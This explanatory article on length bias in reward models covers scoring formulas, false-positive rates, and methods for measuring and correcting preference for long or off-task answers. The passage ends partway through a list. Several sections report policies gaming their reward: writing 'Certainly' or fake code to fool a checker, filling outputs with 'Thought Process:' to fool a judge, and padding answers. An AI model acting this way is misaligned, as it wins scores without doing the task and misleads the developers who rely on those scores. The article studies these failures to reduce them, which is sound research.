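# Length bias in reward models: why overlong and off-task answers score too well, and how gatekeeper checks reduce the error

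## How reward models score answers and what counts as a false positive

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, or picks the better of two answers, as a stand-in for human judgement. AI developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on tasks where most people can tell which of two results they prefer but nobody can write a formula for a good one. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so an error in the scores can end up in the policy's behaviour.

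Some of these errors favour answers that are too long or beside the point. An overlong answer is longer than the prompt allows or than its useful content needs. An off-task answer responds to something other than the prompt or drifts away from it. The following example uses an invented prompt, "In at most 30 words, explain why bread dough rises", with three invented answers and the scores a faulty reward model might give them.

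| Answer | Text | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Stretchy gluten traps the gas in bubbles, so the dough swells. | 23 | 2.0 |
| B | Great question! Bread is one of the oldest foods in the world, and its rise is fascinating. Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Stretchy gluten traps the gas in bubbles, so the dough swells. In short, the yeast makes gas, the gluten holds it, and the dough rises. | 54 | 3.0 |
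| C | Bread turns brown in the oven because heat drives reactions between sugars and proteins in the crust. These reactions also produce the smell of a fresh loaf. | 27 | 2.5 |

A good reward model would rank Answer A first because it is correct and within the word limit. Answer B adds padding to the same two sentences and exceeds the limit. Answer C is true, fluent and within the limit, but it explains browning, which the question didn't ask about.

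### From comparisons to a score

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts, generate two or more answers to each, and ask a labeller which answer is better. Each training pair consists of the answer the labeller preferred, called the chosen answer, and one the labeller ranked lower, called the rejected answer. The labeller may be a person, but Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a strong AI model now does the rating in most of the popular datasets for direct training on pairs. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open language models, took every chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and every rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so each answer's label depended only on which model wrote it.

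The scorer is usually a language model with a small extra layer. That layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or word fragment) of the answer into one number. To connect such numbers with labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 3.0, the difference is −1 and A's predicted chance of winning is 27%. If the labeller in fact chose A, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label) is 1.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss over many thousands of pairs, which for this pair means raising A's score relative to B's.

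Scores of 12 and 13 would give the same 27%, because the formula uses only the gap between scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions give the same preferences between answers to one prompt and the same best policy under the usual training objective. Training on same-prompt pairs therefore leaves an arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores. A 3.0 on the bread question and a 3.0 on a tax question need not mean equal quality, and no particular score means "acceptable".

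Labellers usually compare two answers to the same prompt, though theory does not require it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that they could just as well compare answers to different prompts, and shows that, if scores follow a bell curve, the answers in such pairs would differ more in quality on average.

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they output only a number. A generative reward model first writes out a judgement, and software then extracts the score or verdict from the text. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model prompted to judge. Lambert reprints the judging prompt from MT-Bench, an early chatbot evaluation. It instructs the model to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and it includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Some generative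 reward models judge against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the specific prompt.

Findings differ on which kind works better. Lambert finds that generative models do somewhat worse on reward-model tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, find that they typically do better on some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model. Both findings may be right because the comparisons are different. Generative models take more compute to run because they must generate text for every score.

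### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. On the bread prompt, best-of-3 returns the padded answer B. This leaves the policy unchanged unless developers then fine-tune it on the top-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

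Some versions of rejection sampling pool the answers to all prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones overall. In Lambert's worked example of five prompts with four answers each, the top five answers include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Pooling relies on comparing scores between prompts, but training a reward model on answers to the same prompt leaves those comparisons uncalibrated.

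In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty partly as a way to keep the policy near the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

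Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. The three bread answers average 2.5. Answer B scored half a point above the average and becomes more likely, while answer A scored half a point below and becomes less likely. Answer C scored exactly the average, so GRPO doesn't push its probability up or down, even though it never addresses the question.

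Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate scoring step and trains the policy on labelled pairs. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and show that the best policy for any reward function r satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the trained policy, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two answers to that prompt. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy's own probabilities in the place of scores.

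A reward model can still supply the labels. Developers score two answers, label the higher-scoring one chosen and the other rejected, and run DPO on the pair. With the scores above, B would be chosen and A rejected, so DPO would train the policy towards padding.

### False positives in checks and in comparisons

A false positive is a bad answer that the reward model passes or ranks above a better one. These two kinds of error need to be counted differently.

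For a pass/fail check, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, use the standard rates:

- False-positive rate = P(check passes the answer | answer is bad)
- False-negative rate = P(check rejects the answer | answer is good)

Suppose a check screens 200 bad answers and 50 good ones. It passes 20 of the bad answers and rejects 5 of the good ones, an error rate of 10% on each group. Yet 20 of the 65 answers that pass are bad, nearly a third, because there were four times as many bad answers as good ones.

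In practice, a checker can make one kind of error far more often than the other. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A checker built from fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Generative judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. In tests by El Mansouri and colleagues, the scalar reward model AceMath-7B-RM mostly made the opposite error, rejecting 39.2% of correct answers and passing only 2.0% of incorrect ones.

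To use a scalar reward model as a pass/fail check, someone has to choose a pass mark. With a pass mark of 2.2, the bread answers produce two false positives (B and C) and one false negative (A). Adding 10 to every score would make all three pass at the same pass mark, without changing anything the model learned from comparisons. A scalar model's false-positive rate is therefore defined only for a given pass mark.

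Pairwise comparison needs no threshold. The model makes an error when it scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, and the error rate is the share of labelled pairs it gets wrong. Random guessing gives an error rate of 50%. Each error overrates one answer and underrates the other, so errors can't be separated into false positives and false negatives unless one counts only pairs in which the rejected answer has a known fault. For example, when the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is overlong, every misranking is a false positive for length.

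Best-of-n selection raises a low error rate. Suppose 2% of answers are bad but score higher than any good answer. The highest-scoring of 30 independent samples will be one of these bad answers 45% of the time, compared with 2% for a single sample.

### Random errors and errors a policy can exploit

Whether a given error rate ruins training depends heavily on the pattern of the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, among answers of equal true quality, its probability doesn't depend on the prompt or the answer's text. A systematic error depends on the prompt and on some property of the answer, such as its length, its format or a keyword.

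Random errors weaken the training signal but usually don't change its direction. With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, good answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but good answers still score higher on average. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models, though. A Llama model in the same work collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions.

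Training amplifies a systematic error in the reward model. A few of the answers the policy samples happen to contain the feature that triggers the error. Those answers receive undeserved reward, so the algorithm makes them more probable, and the next batch contains more of them. The false-positive rate therefore rises during training, and a low rate measured before training offers little protection.

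Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where the correct answer is always known. They took a perfect checker, added one kind of error at a time, and used each altered checker to train two small models, Qwen and OLMo. The table gives the percentage of sums each model solved on a single try after training. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo solved 16.2%.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
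|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The checkers in the last two rows differ by one word. With "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer passed, no answer stood out from its group, and learning stalled. With "python", the models began to write imitation program code followed by an arbitrary number, and lost their earlier ability to do arithmetic.

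To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues used the true reward to compare answers containing a trigger with the average answer. Common triggers led to collapse when the answers containing them were worse than average, and to a plateau when those answers were better. Rare triggers that appeared in worse answers tended to disappear during training. In another test, they halved the band of near-misses that the checker accepted, leaving only values on one side of the truth. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse, probably because the one-sided band pushed the models to overshoot or undershoot.

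These were artificial faults in a pass/fail check on arithmetic, which is quite different from a learned model that scores prose. But language models acting as judges have failed in much the same way without anyone planting a fault. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the off-task words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct answers. Policies don't always learn to exploit a judge's biases, however. When Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in judges, policies exploited only six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps.

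Not every error is harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can be drawn to mediocre answers and stay stuck on them for arbitrarily long, so an error that withholds reward from such answers may help. In its analysis, the harm from a misranking depends on the starting policy and the training algorithm as well as the reward model, which a count of misranked pairs doesn't take into account.

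In the arithmetic study's one direct test of length as a trigger, Egashira and colleagues had the checker pass wrong answers whose length fell within a set interval. In most settings this only slowed training, and the false-positive rate stayed below 30%. The rate rose to around 50% and learning levelled off mainly when the interval was wide or lay near 300, the length the models settled on under a clean checker. Padding should be considerably easier to learn from a reward model that adds a little to the score for each extra sentence, because almost any answer can take another sentence and each one would raise the score. The interval gave no partial credit for getting closer to it.

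## Length bias defined and measured from scores

How much a policy can gain from padding depends on how extra words change the reward model's score. Researchers call this effect "length bias", but they use the term for three different quantities, and a reward model can have a high value on one and zero on another.

### Three quantities with one name

The easiest to compute is the correlation between score and length. If r is an answer's score and L its word count, then over all the answers in a test set

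correlation = Cov(r, L) / (SD(r) × SD(L))

where Cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. This is Pearson's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so extreme scores matter less.

The equal-quality gap compares long and short answers that are equally good. With E for an average and k for a level of quality,

gap(k) = E[r | long, quality = k] − E[r | short, quality = k]

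The padding effect compares an answer y to a prompt x with a version of the same answer, y⁺, that someone has lengthened without improving it:

padding effect = E[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y)]

Length bias in the strict sense is a positive padding effect. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias similarly, as a systematic change in the verdict when something irrelevant to the task varies and quality stays fixed. It distinguishes bias from judgement error, where the judge gets quality wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. A judge that passes a long wrong answer may have missed the mistake rather than favoured the answer's length.

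An invented example separates the three quantities. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 words contain 2, 4 and 6 correct facts. One scorer counts facts, and the other gives one point per 100 words. The last row is the 100-word answer with another 100 words of padding added.

| Answer | Words | Correct facts | Fact counter's score | Word counter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 200 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
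| Long | 300 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Short, padded | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Over the three original answers, both scorers have a correlation of exactly 1 with length. No two of those answers contain the same number of facts, so the equal-quality gap can't be calculated from them. The scorers differ on the padded answer. The fact counter still gives 2, a padding effect of zero, while the word counter's score rises from 1 to 2. Adding the padded answer to the test set lowers the fact counter's correlation only to 0.85, so a scorer that ignores length completely can still have a correlation that high.

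The equal-quality gap can also be misleading. Suppose a scorer gives a point for every bulleted list, and among answers with four facts, the longer ones tend to have more lists. The longer answers will score higher at equal quality, but adding 100 words of plain prose to any of them would not change its score. The scorer is biased towards lists, so a length penalty would be the wrong remedy.

### Cases that test the definition

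Deleting a step to shorten a proof makes it a worse answer, so a reward model should score it lower. A fair test of length bias would keep every step and add sentences that restate what the reader already knows.

When a prompt asks for 50 words, length is part of quality. Words past the limit make the answer worse, so a good reward model should have a negative padding effect there. A model with an effect of exactly zero has no length bias under the definition, but it still fails to penalize overlong answers. For example, the fact counter would score the padded bread answer as highly as the one that kept to the word limit.

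Repetition adds length without new information, and at least one judge penalised it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which GPT-4 compared its own answers with versions that repeated the same text three times. The tripled answers won less than half the time. But few policies would repeat whole answers, and a judge that penalises verbatim repetition may still reward a closing summary in new words, so an effect measured with one kind of padding may not hold for another.

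Length bias is hardest to define when readers like detail. In the same work, human raters preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, but preferred its detailed answers 61.6% of the time. If readers want the detail, it improves the answer, and a higher score for it isn't bias. The definition therefore needs a stated standard of quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses the majority view of three human judges, and finds that preference models are skewed towards length and four other features and poorly calibrated to human preferences. But length may also sway the human judges behind any such standard, and a reward model that copied their error perfectly would then look unbiased.

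### Length as evidence of quality

Longer answers usually contain more, so part of the correlation between length and score is legitimate. Hu and colleagues formalise this by splitting an answer's quality Q into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

where z is the answer and x the instruction. D, which they call desirability, is the probability that the judge accepts the answer; it covers such things as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and they assume it doesn't depend on length. H, or information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy. On this account length affects the verdict mainly by way of H.

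To test desirability, the researchers told GPT-4 to write biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or verbose answers while keeping the entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. Each type lost to the ordinary answers more often than it won, while answers written to be logical won more often than they lost. To test information mass, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers without restricting desirability. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Entropy was highest in the detailed answers and lowest in the concise ones.

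All ten reward models also ranked the three styles in that order, with average scores of 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 4.09 for detailed ones. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of length bias, but that conclusion doesn't follow from their own theory. Human raters put the styles in the same order, and the detailed answers held more information as well as more words, so a model that only counted facts could have produced the same ranking.

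Entropy measures how much varied content a text has, whether or not the reader needs it, so a true but irrelevant paragraph adds to H. The theory can count such a paragraph against D instead, but D is defined by what the judge accepts, so it is hard to imagine a result that the two terms together couldn't fit. GPT-4 also both wrote the baseline answers and acted as the judge, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

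The same paper also proposes a more practical method, which compares answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each test answer with the reference in its own band. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average length from 184 to 267 words and the win rate against the usual references by 8.3 percentage points. Against length-matched references, the gain was 7.0 points. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the references differ, but most of the improvement seems to remain after matching for length. However, forcing a reference into a length band may make it a worse answer.

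#### Letting the prompt decide

If length matters more for some prompts than others, a uniform correction will be wrong for many of them. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to "Explain to me like I'm five", where they expect readers to want a fuller answer, with a question about what gives garlic its spice, where a direct reply will do. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), gives the reward model three outputs and combines them:

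r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length(x, y)

The weight w depends only on the prompt. One loss term pushes the quality output's correlation with token count towards zero and raises the length output's correlation with it. Another keeps the weights that produce the two outputs orthogonal, which discourages them from using the same internal features. The usual Bradley-Terry loss on the combined score trains the model to set w for each prompt.

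Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons of answers to questions. They compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model and two earlier corrections, one that alters the training data (Bal) and one that alters the model (ODIN).

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with length | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs (%) | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs (%) |
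|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.51 | 64.2 | 19.5 |
| Bal | 59.1 | −0.11 | 37.2 | 44.3 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 39.1 | 45.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | −0.02 | 46.6 | 30.5 |

The uniform corrections brought the correlation close to zero but lowered accuracy by three to four points, which suggests that length carried some useful information. ALBM brought the correlation even closer to zero and raised accuracy by a point. It still takes length into account, as the formula shows, even though the correlation is near zero.

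Bu and colleagues also measured how much each model relies on length. They lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and took the absolute difference in accuracy between the two versions. On posts from four online forums, ALBM relied more on length where people's ratings correlated more with length, while ODIN relied on length less than ALBM in all four.

The policies trained with these reward models also differed in answer length. Answers averaged 198 words before reinforcement learning, 261 after training with the ordinary reward model and 228 after training with ALBM. GPT-4o judged the ALBM policy's answer better in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's better in 28%, with the rest tied. GPT-4o could have its own length bias, but here it more often chose the policy with the shorter answers.

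These results are weaker evidence for adapting to the prompt than they first appear. Bu and colleagues sorted the WebGPT pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, without independently judging which questions call for a long reply. The error columns therefore mostly show how each model does when the labeller chose the longer or the shorter answer. The model learns the weight w from the same labels, so if labellers wrongly preferred padded answers to some kinds of question, it will learn a high weight for those questions.

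A deeper problem is that training ties the length output to the number of tokens, not to their content, so padding can raise an answer's ALBM score wherever w is positive. ALBM may predict preferences better than a uniform correction and still have a length bias in the strict sense. Bu and colleagues add that length exploitation didn't appear in every model and dataset they tried.

### Estimating the padding effect by rewriting

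Measuring the padding effect requires pairs of answers that differ only in length. Ordinary datasets don't contain such pairs, so *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to create them. It first labels each answer in a dataset as long or short. The naive estimate of the effect of length is the average score of the long answers minus that of the short ones, but this difference also includes the effects of everything else that tends to come with length.

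Their alternative begins with a prompt telling GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o still makes other changes, such as correcting typos, whether it is lengthening or shortening the answer. Because typos lower reward model scores, comparing the original's score with the rewrite's would not isolate the effect of length.

One example from Reber and colleagues is a short forum post, beginning in lower case, about the controls of shooting games. The reward model ArmoRM scored it 0.1167 and scored GPT-4o's longer version 0.1546, an apparent gain of 0.038 from length. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o shorten the longer version. The new short answer was as tidy as the long one and scored 0.1474, which left a gain of about 0.007 from length and showed that most of the apparent effect had come from the tidying.

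RATE always compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. For answers that were short to begin with, the estimate is the average of

r(x, longer(y)) − r(x, shorter(longer(y)))

and for answers that were long to begin with, it is the average of

r(x, longer(shorter(y))) − r(x, shorter(y))

The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the number of short and long answers. The two can differ, because lengthening a short answer may raise its score by more than shortening a long one lowers it. The estimate for short answers is probably more useful for predicting what a policy will learn.

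Reber and colleagues prove that the RATE estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. GPT-4o's unintended changes must follow the same distribution whether it lengthens or shortens a response, and their effect on the score must not depend on length or on anything the rewriter leaves unchanged. They also ran a test with a known answer, using as the reward model a classifier of film reviews that should respond to whether a review is positive and not to its length. They selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this artificial correlation grew, the naive estimate rose, the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and RATE stayed near zero.

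For real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested one of the same models, FsfairX, on labelled pairs. It picked the preferred answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was the longer of the pair and 77.9% when it was the shorter. The two groups contain different prompts and answers, so length may not explain all of the difference.

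RATE's first assumption is doubtful when the attribute is length. A model told to lengthen an answer will often add an example or a fact, and one told to shorten it will drop some, so these changes depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't cancel. RATE then measures the effect of words and content together, which would usually overstate the effect of pure padding. The small estimates are therefore stronger evidence against a large padding effect, though they come from a few open reward models from 2024.

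### Length-controlled win rates

When rewriting every answer isn't practical, a regression can adjust for length afterwards. The best-known example is from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, not reward models. A GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. This rate is easy to inflate by asking for more detail. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

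They set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For a model m and baseline b, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((L_m − L_b) / SD) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The first term represents the general strength of the two models. The middle term represents the effect of length. It divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies the tanh function so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ values allow that difficulty to affect each model differently. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions when the middle term is set to zero.

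Suppose the strength term is −0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 45% to 60%.

This correction narrowed the baseline model's range from between 22.9% and 64.3% to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on votes by human users, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the evidence for a real improvement was borderline (p = 0.07). Dividing the win rate by a function of length gave a correlation of 0.96, and averaging separately over longer and shorter answers gave 0.95.

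The regression gives each model a single length coefficient φ, so it assumes that an extra paragraph has the same effect on the log-odds whether the instruction asks for an essay or a date. It also treats all of length's effect as unwanted, including any that comes from useful information in longer answers. Finally, it relies on equal length being a sensible basis for comparison, which Dubois and colleagues describe as a simplifying assumption.

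*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the data must also include both long and short answers from every model, a requirement statisticians call positivity. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression has little basis for predicting how that model would do at equal length. The three original answers in the fact-counting example had the same defect.

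A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to their length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute bad results to the model first, reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

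Hu and colleagues object that length-controlled win rates differ from human win rates. For GPT-4's concise answers, the human win rate was 10.8%, the raw AlpacaEval figure 16.0% and the length-controlled figure 35.2%. For an answer style designed to be both detailed and relevant, the three figures were 66.7%, 70.2% and 49.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the raters judged the answers as written, while the length-controlled figure estimates how they would have fared at equal length. It does show how much the correction can lower the score of answers that people preferred.

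### Correlations in recent reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took several measurements of the same five reward models. Four were near the top of the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, and the fifth is an older model built on the DeBERTa language model. The table gives correlations between score and length on three datasets: RewardBench 2, AlpacaEval's instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

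| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts pooled (Spearman) | AlpacaEval, within each prompt (Pearson) | GSM8K, within each question (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

The pooled correlations are all positive and some are large. Most are close to zero when computed within a prompt, using the 64 answers each reward model scored for the same question. The datasets and coefficients differ, which may account for part of the drop, but pooling can also mislead because each prompt's scores carry an arbitrary offset. If prompts that call for long answers have high offsets, the pooled correlation will be positive even if the reward model never favours the longer of two answers to the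 same prompt. Best-of-n sampling and GRPO compare answers within a prompt, so the within-prompt correlations are the relevant ones for these methods.

The same caution applies to the pooled correlation of 0.533 that *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports for a standard reward model on the RM-Bench test set.

Fein and colleagues also tested directly how lengthening a solution affects its score. For each GSM8K problem, they took a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, about 171 and 184 words on average. They then had a language model expand the correct one to about 477 words without changing its final answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

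| Reward model | Correct solution at ordinary length (%) | Correct solution expanded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa was no better than chance at ordinary length and did far better when the correct solution was the long one, which is the familiar length bias. The four newer models did worse with the expanded solutions, although all four had positive pooled correlations with length. Fein and colleagues attribute the drop to overcorrection, since the models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

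That explanation is plausible, but the test relied on single rewrites. The small model that expanded the solutions may have introduced mistakes or clumsy explanations, and a 477-word solution to a school arithmetic problem is arguably a worse answer even if it contains no errors. Either would justify some loss of score, but a penalty so large that an incorrect solution scores higher is harder to defend.

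## Why training on comparisons teaches reward models to prefer length

A reward model can unintentionally learn to favour long answers. Labellers choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter. The model is trained to predict their choices, so it learns to use features that help it do so, and length is one of the easiest to detect. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards longer answers because they score higher.

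### Labellers choose longer answers more often

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and rejected answers in four large collections. Chosen answers were longer on average in all four. They had 20% more words where Chatbot Arena users chose, and 13% and 36% more in two collections where GPT-4 chose. In UltraFeedback, the collection with the 13% difference, GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate scores reduced the bias, though the two GPT-4 collections also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

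Other datasets have smaller gaps. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports average lengths of 79.6 for chosen and 75.7 for rejected answers in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 for summaries of Reddit posts. The dataset in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) has averages of 956 and 940 characters.

How often the longer answer wins is more useful for predicting what a reward model will learn. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack (technical questions from the StackExchange forums) and 63.1% in RLCD (machine-written dialogues).

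Many choices of the longer answer were probably right, since longer answers tend to contain more. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers in a set of clinical comparisons were systematically longer even where they were no better on the qualities that matter for safety.

The data can also be skewed without a labeller. When developers take every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from another, any difference in the two models' habits distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) calls length a "trivial shortcut" in such pairs from the Qwen and Gemma model families. Matching lengths may not be enough, because an Olmo 2 pair with little difference in length still differed in style and gave poor results in training.

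### What the loss does with a small skew

Suppose a reward model could detect only which answer is longer, and added b points to that answer's score. If labellers choose the longer answer with frequency q, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at

b = ln(q / (1 − q))

which gives 0.23 points for WebGPT, 0.39 for Stack and 0.54 for RLCD. The loss is the same whether labellers chose those answers for their length or for something that came with it.

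A reward model that could also measure quality would need a length bonus only to account for choices that quality didn't explain, and might not need one at all. But quality is hard to learn. The ordinary WebGPT reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained agreed with labellers on 61.5% of test pairs, not far above the rate for always picking the longer answer. Measuring length requires no understanding of the question, so length easily enters the prompt-free reward, the part of a score that depends on the answer alone.

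Fein and colleagues found direct evidence that reward models represent length simply. They subtracted a model's average internal state for concise solutions from its average for wordy ones to get a single direction in the model's internal space. Removing that direction cut the DeBERTa model's pooled correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067.

Singhal and colleagues also looked at which training pairs a reward model learns from. They trained a model for several passes through the data and recorded the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in every pair. Most gaps stayed near zero. When the model confidently favoured one answer, it was usually the longer one, whether or not the labeller had chosen it. A fairly small group of easy pairs may therefore have taught the model to rely on length.

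*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gave an early causal account of this problem. It treats length as a confounder, associated with both the features of a good answer and the labeller's choice, so a model can fit the labels by using either length or those features. A test set from the same labellers contains the same association, so good test accuracy doesn't rule out the length shortcut. The reward model's errors appear later, when the policy writes answers unlike the training data.

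One remedy, a product of experts, trains a large and a small reward model together so that their combined output fits the labels. The small model has a higher learning rate and receives noisy input, which should make it learn crude features such as length. Developers then discard it and use the large one. In one experiment, answers grew by 34% with an ordinary reward model and by 14% with the corrected one. Human evaluators gave the policy trained with the corrected model a 57.5% win rate over the other policy, counting ties as half a win.

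In the run that used only the small model, answers grew by 33%, almost as much as with the full-sized reward model, but a separate reward model scored them much lower. Crude features were apparently enough to produce nearly all the growth. However, the method doesn't specifically target length, so the small model may also learn other simple features, including useful ones.

### How much of the improvement was length

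Researchers already knew that RLHF made answers longer, but had mostly treated this as a side effect of the algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* established how much of the apparent improvement depended on it. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, in three settings:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
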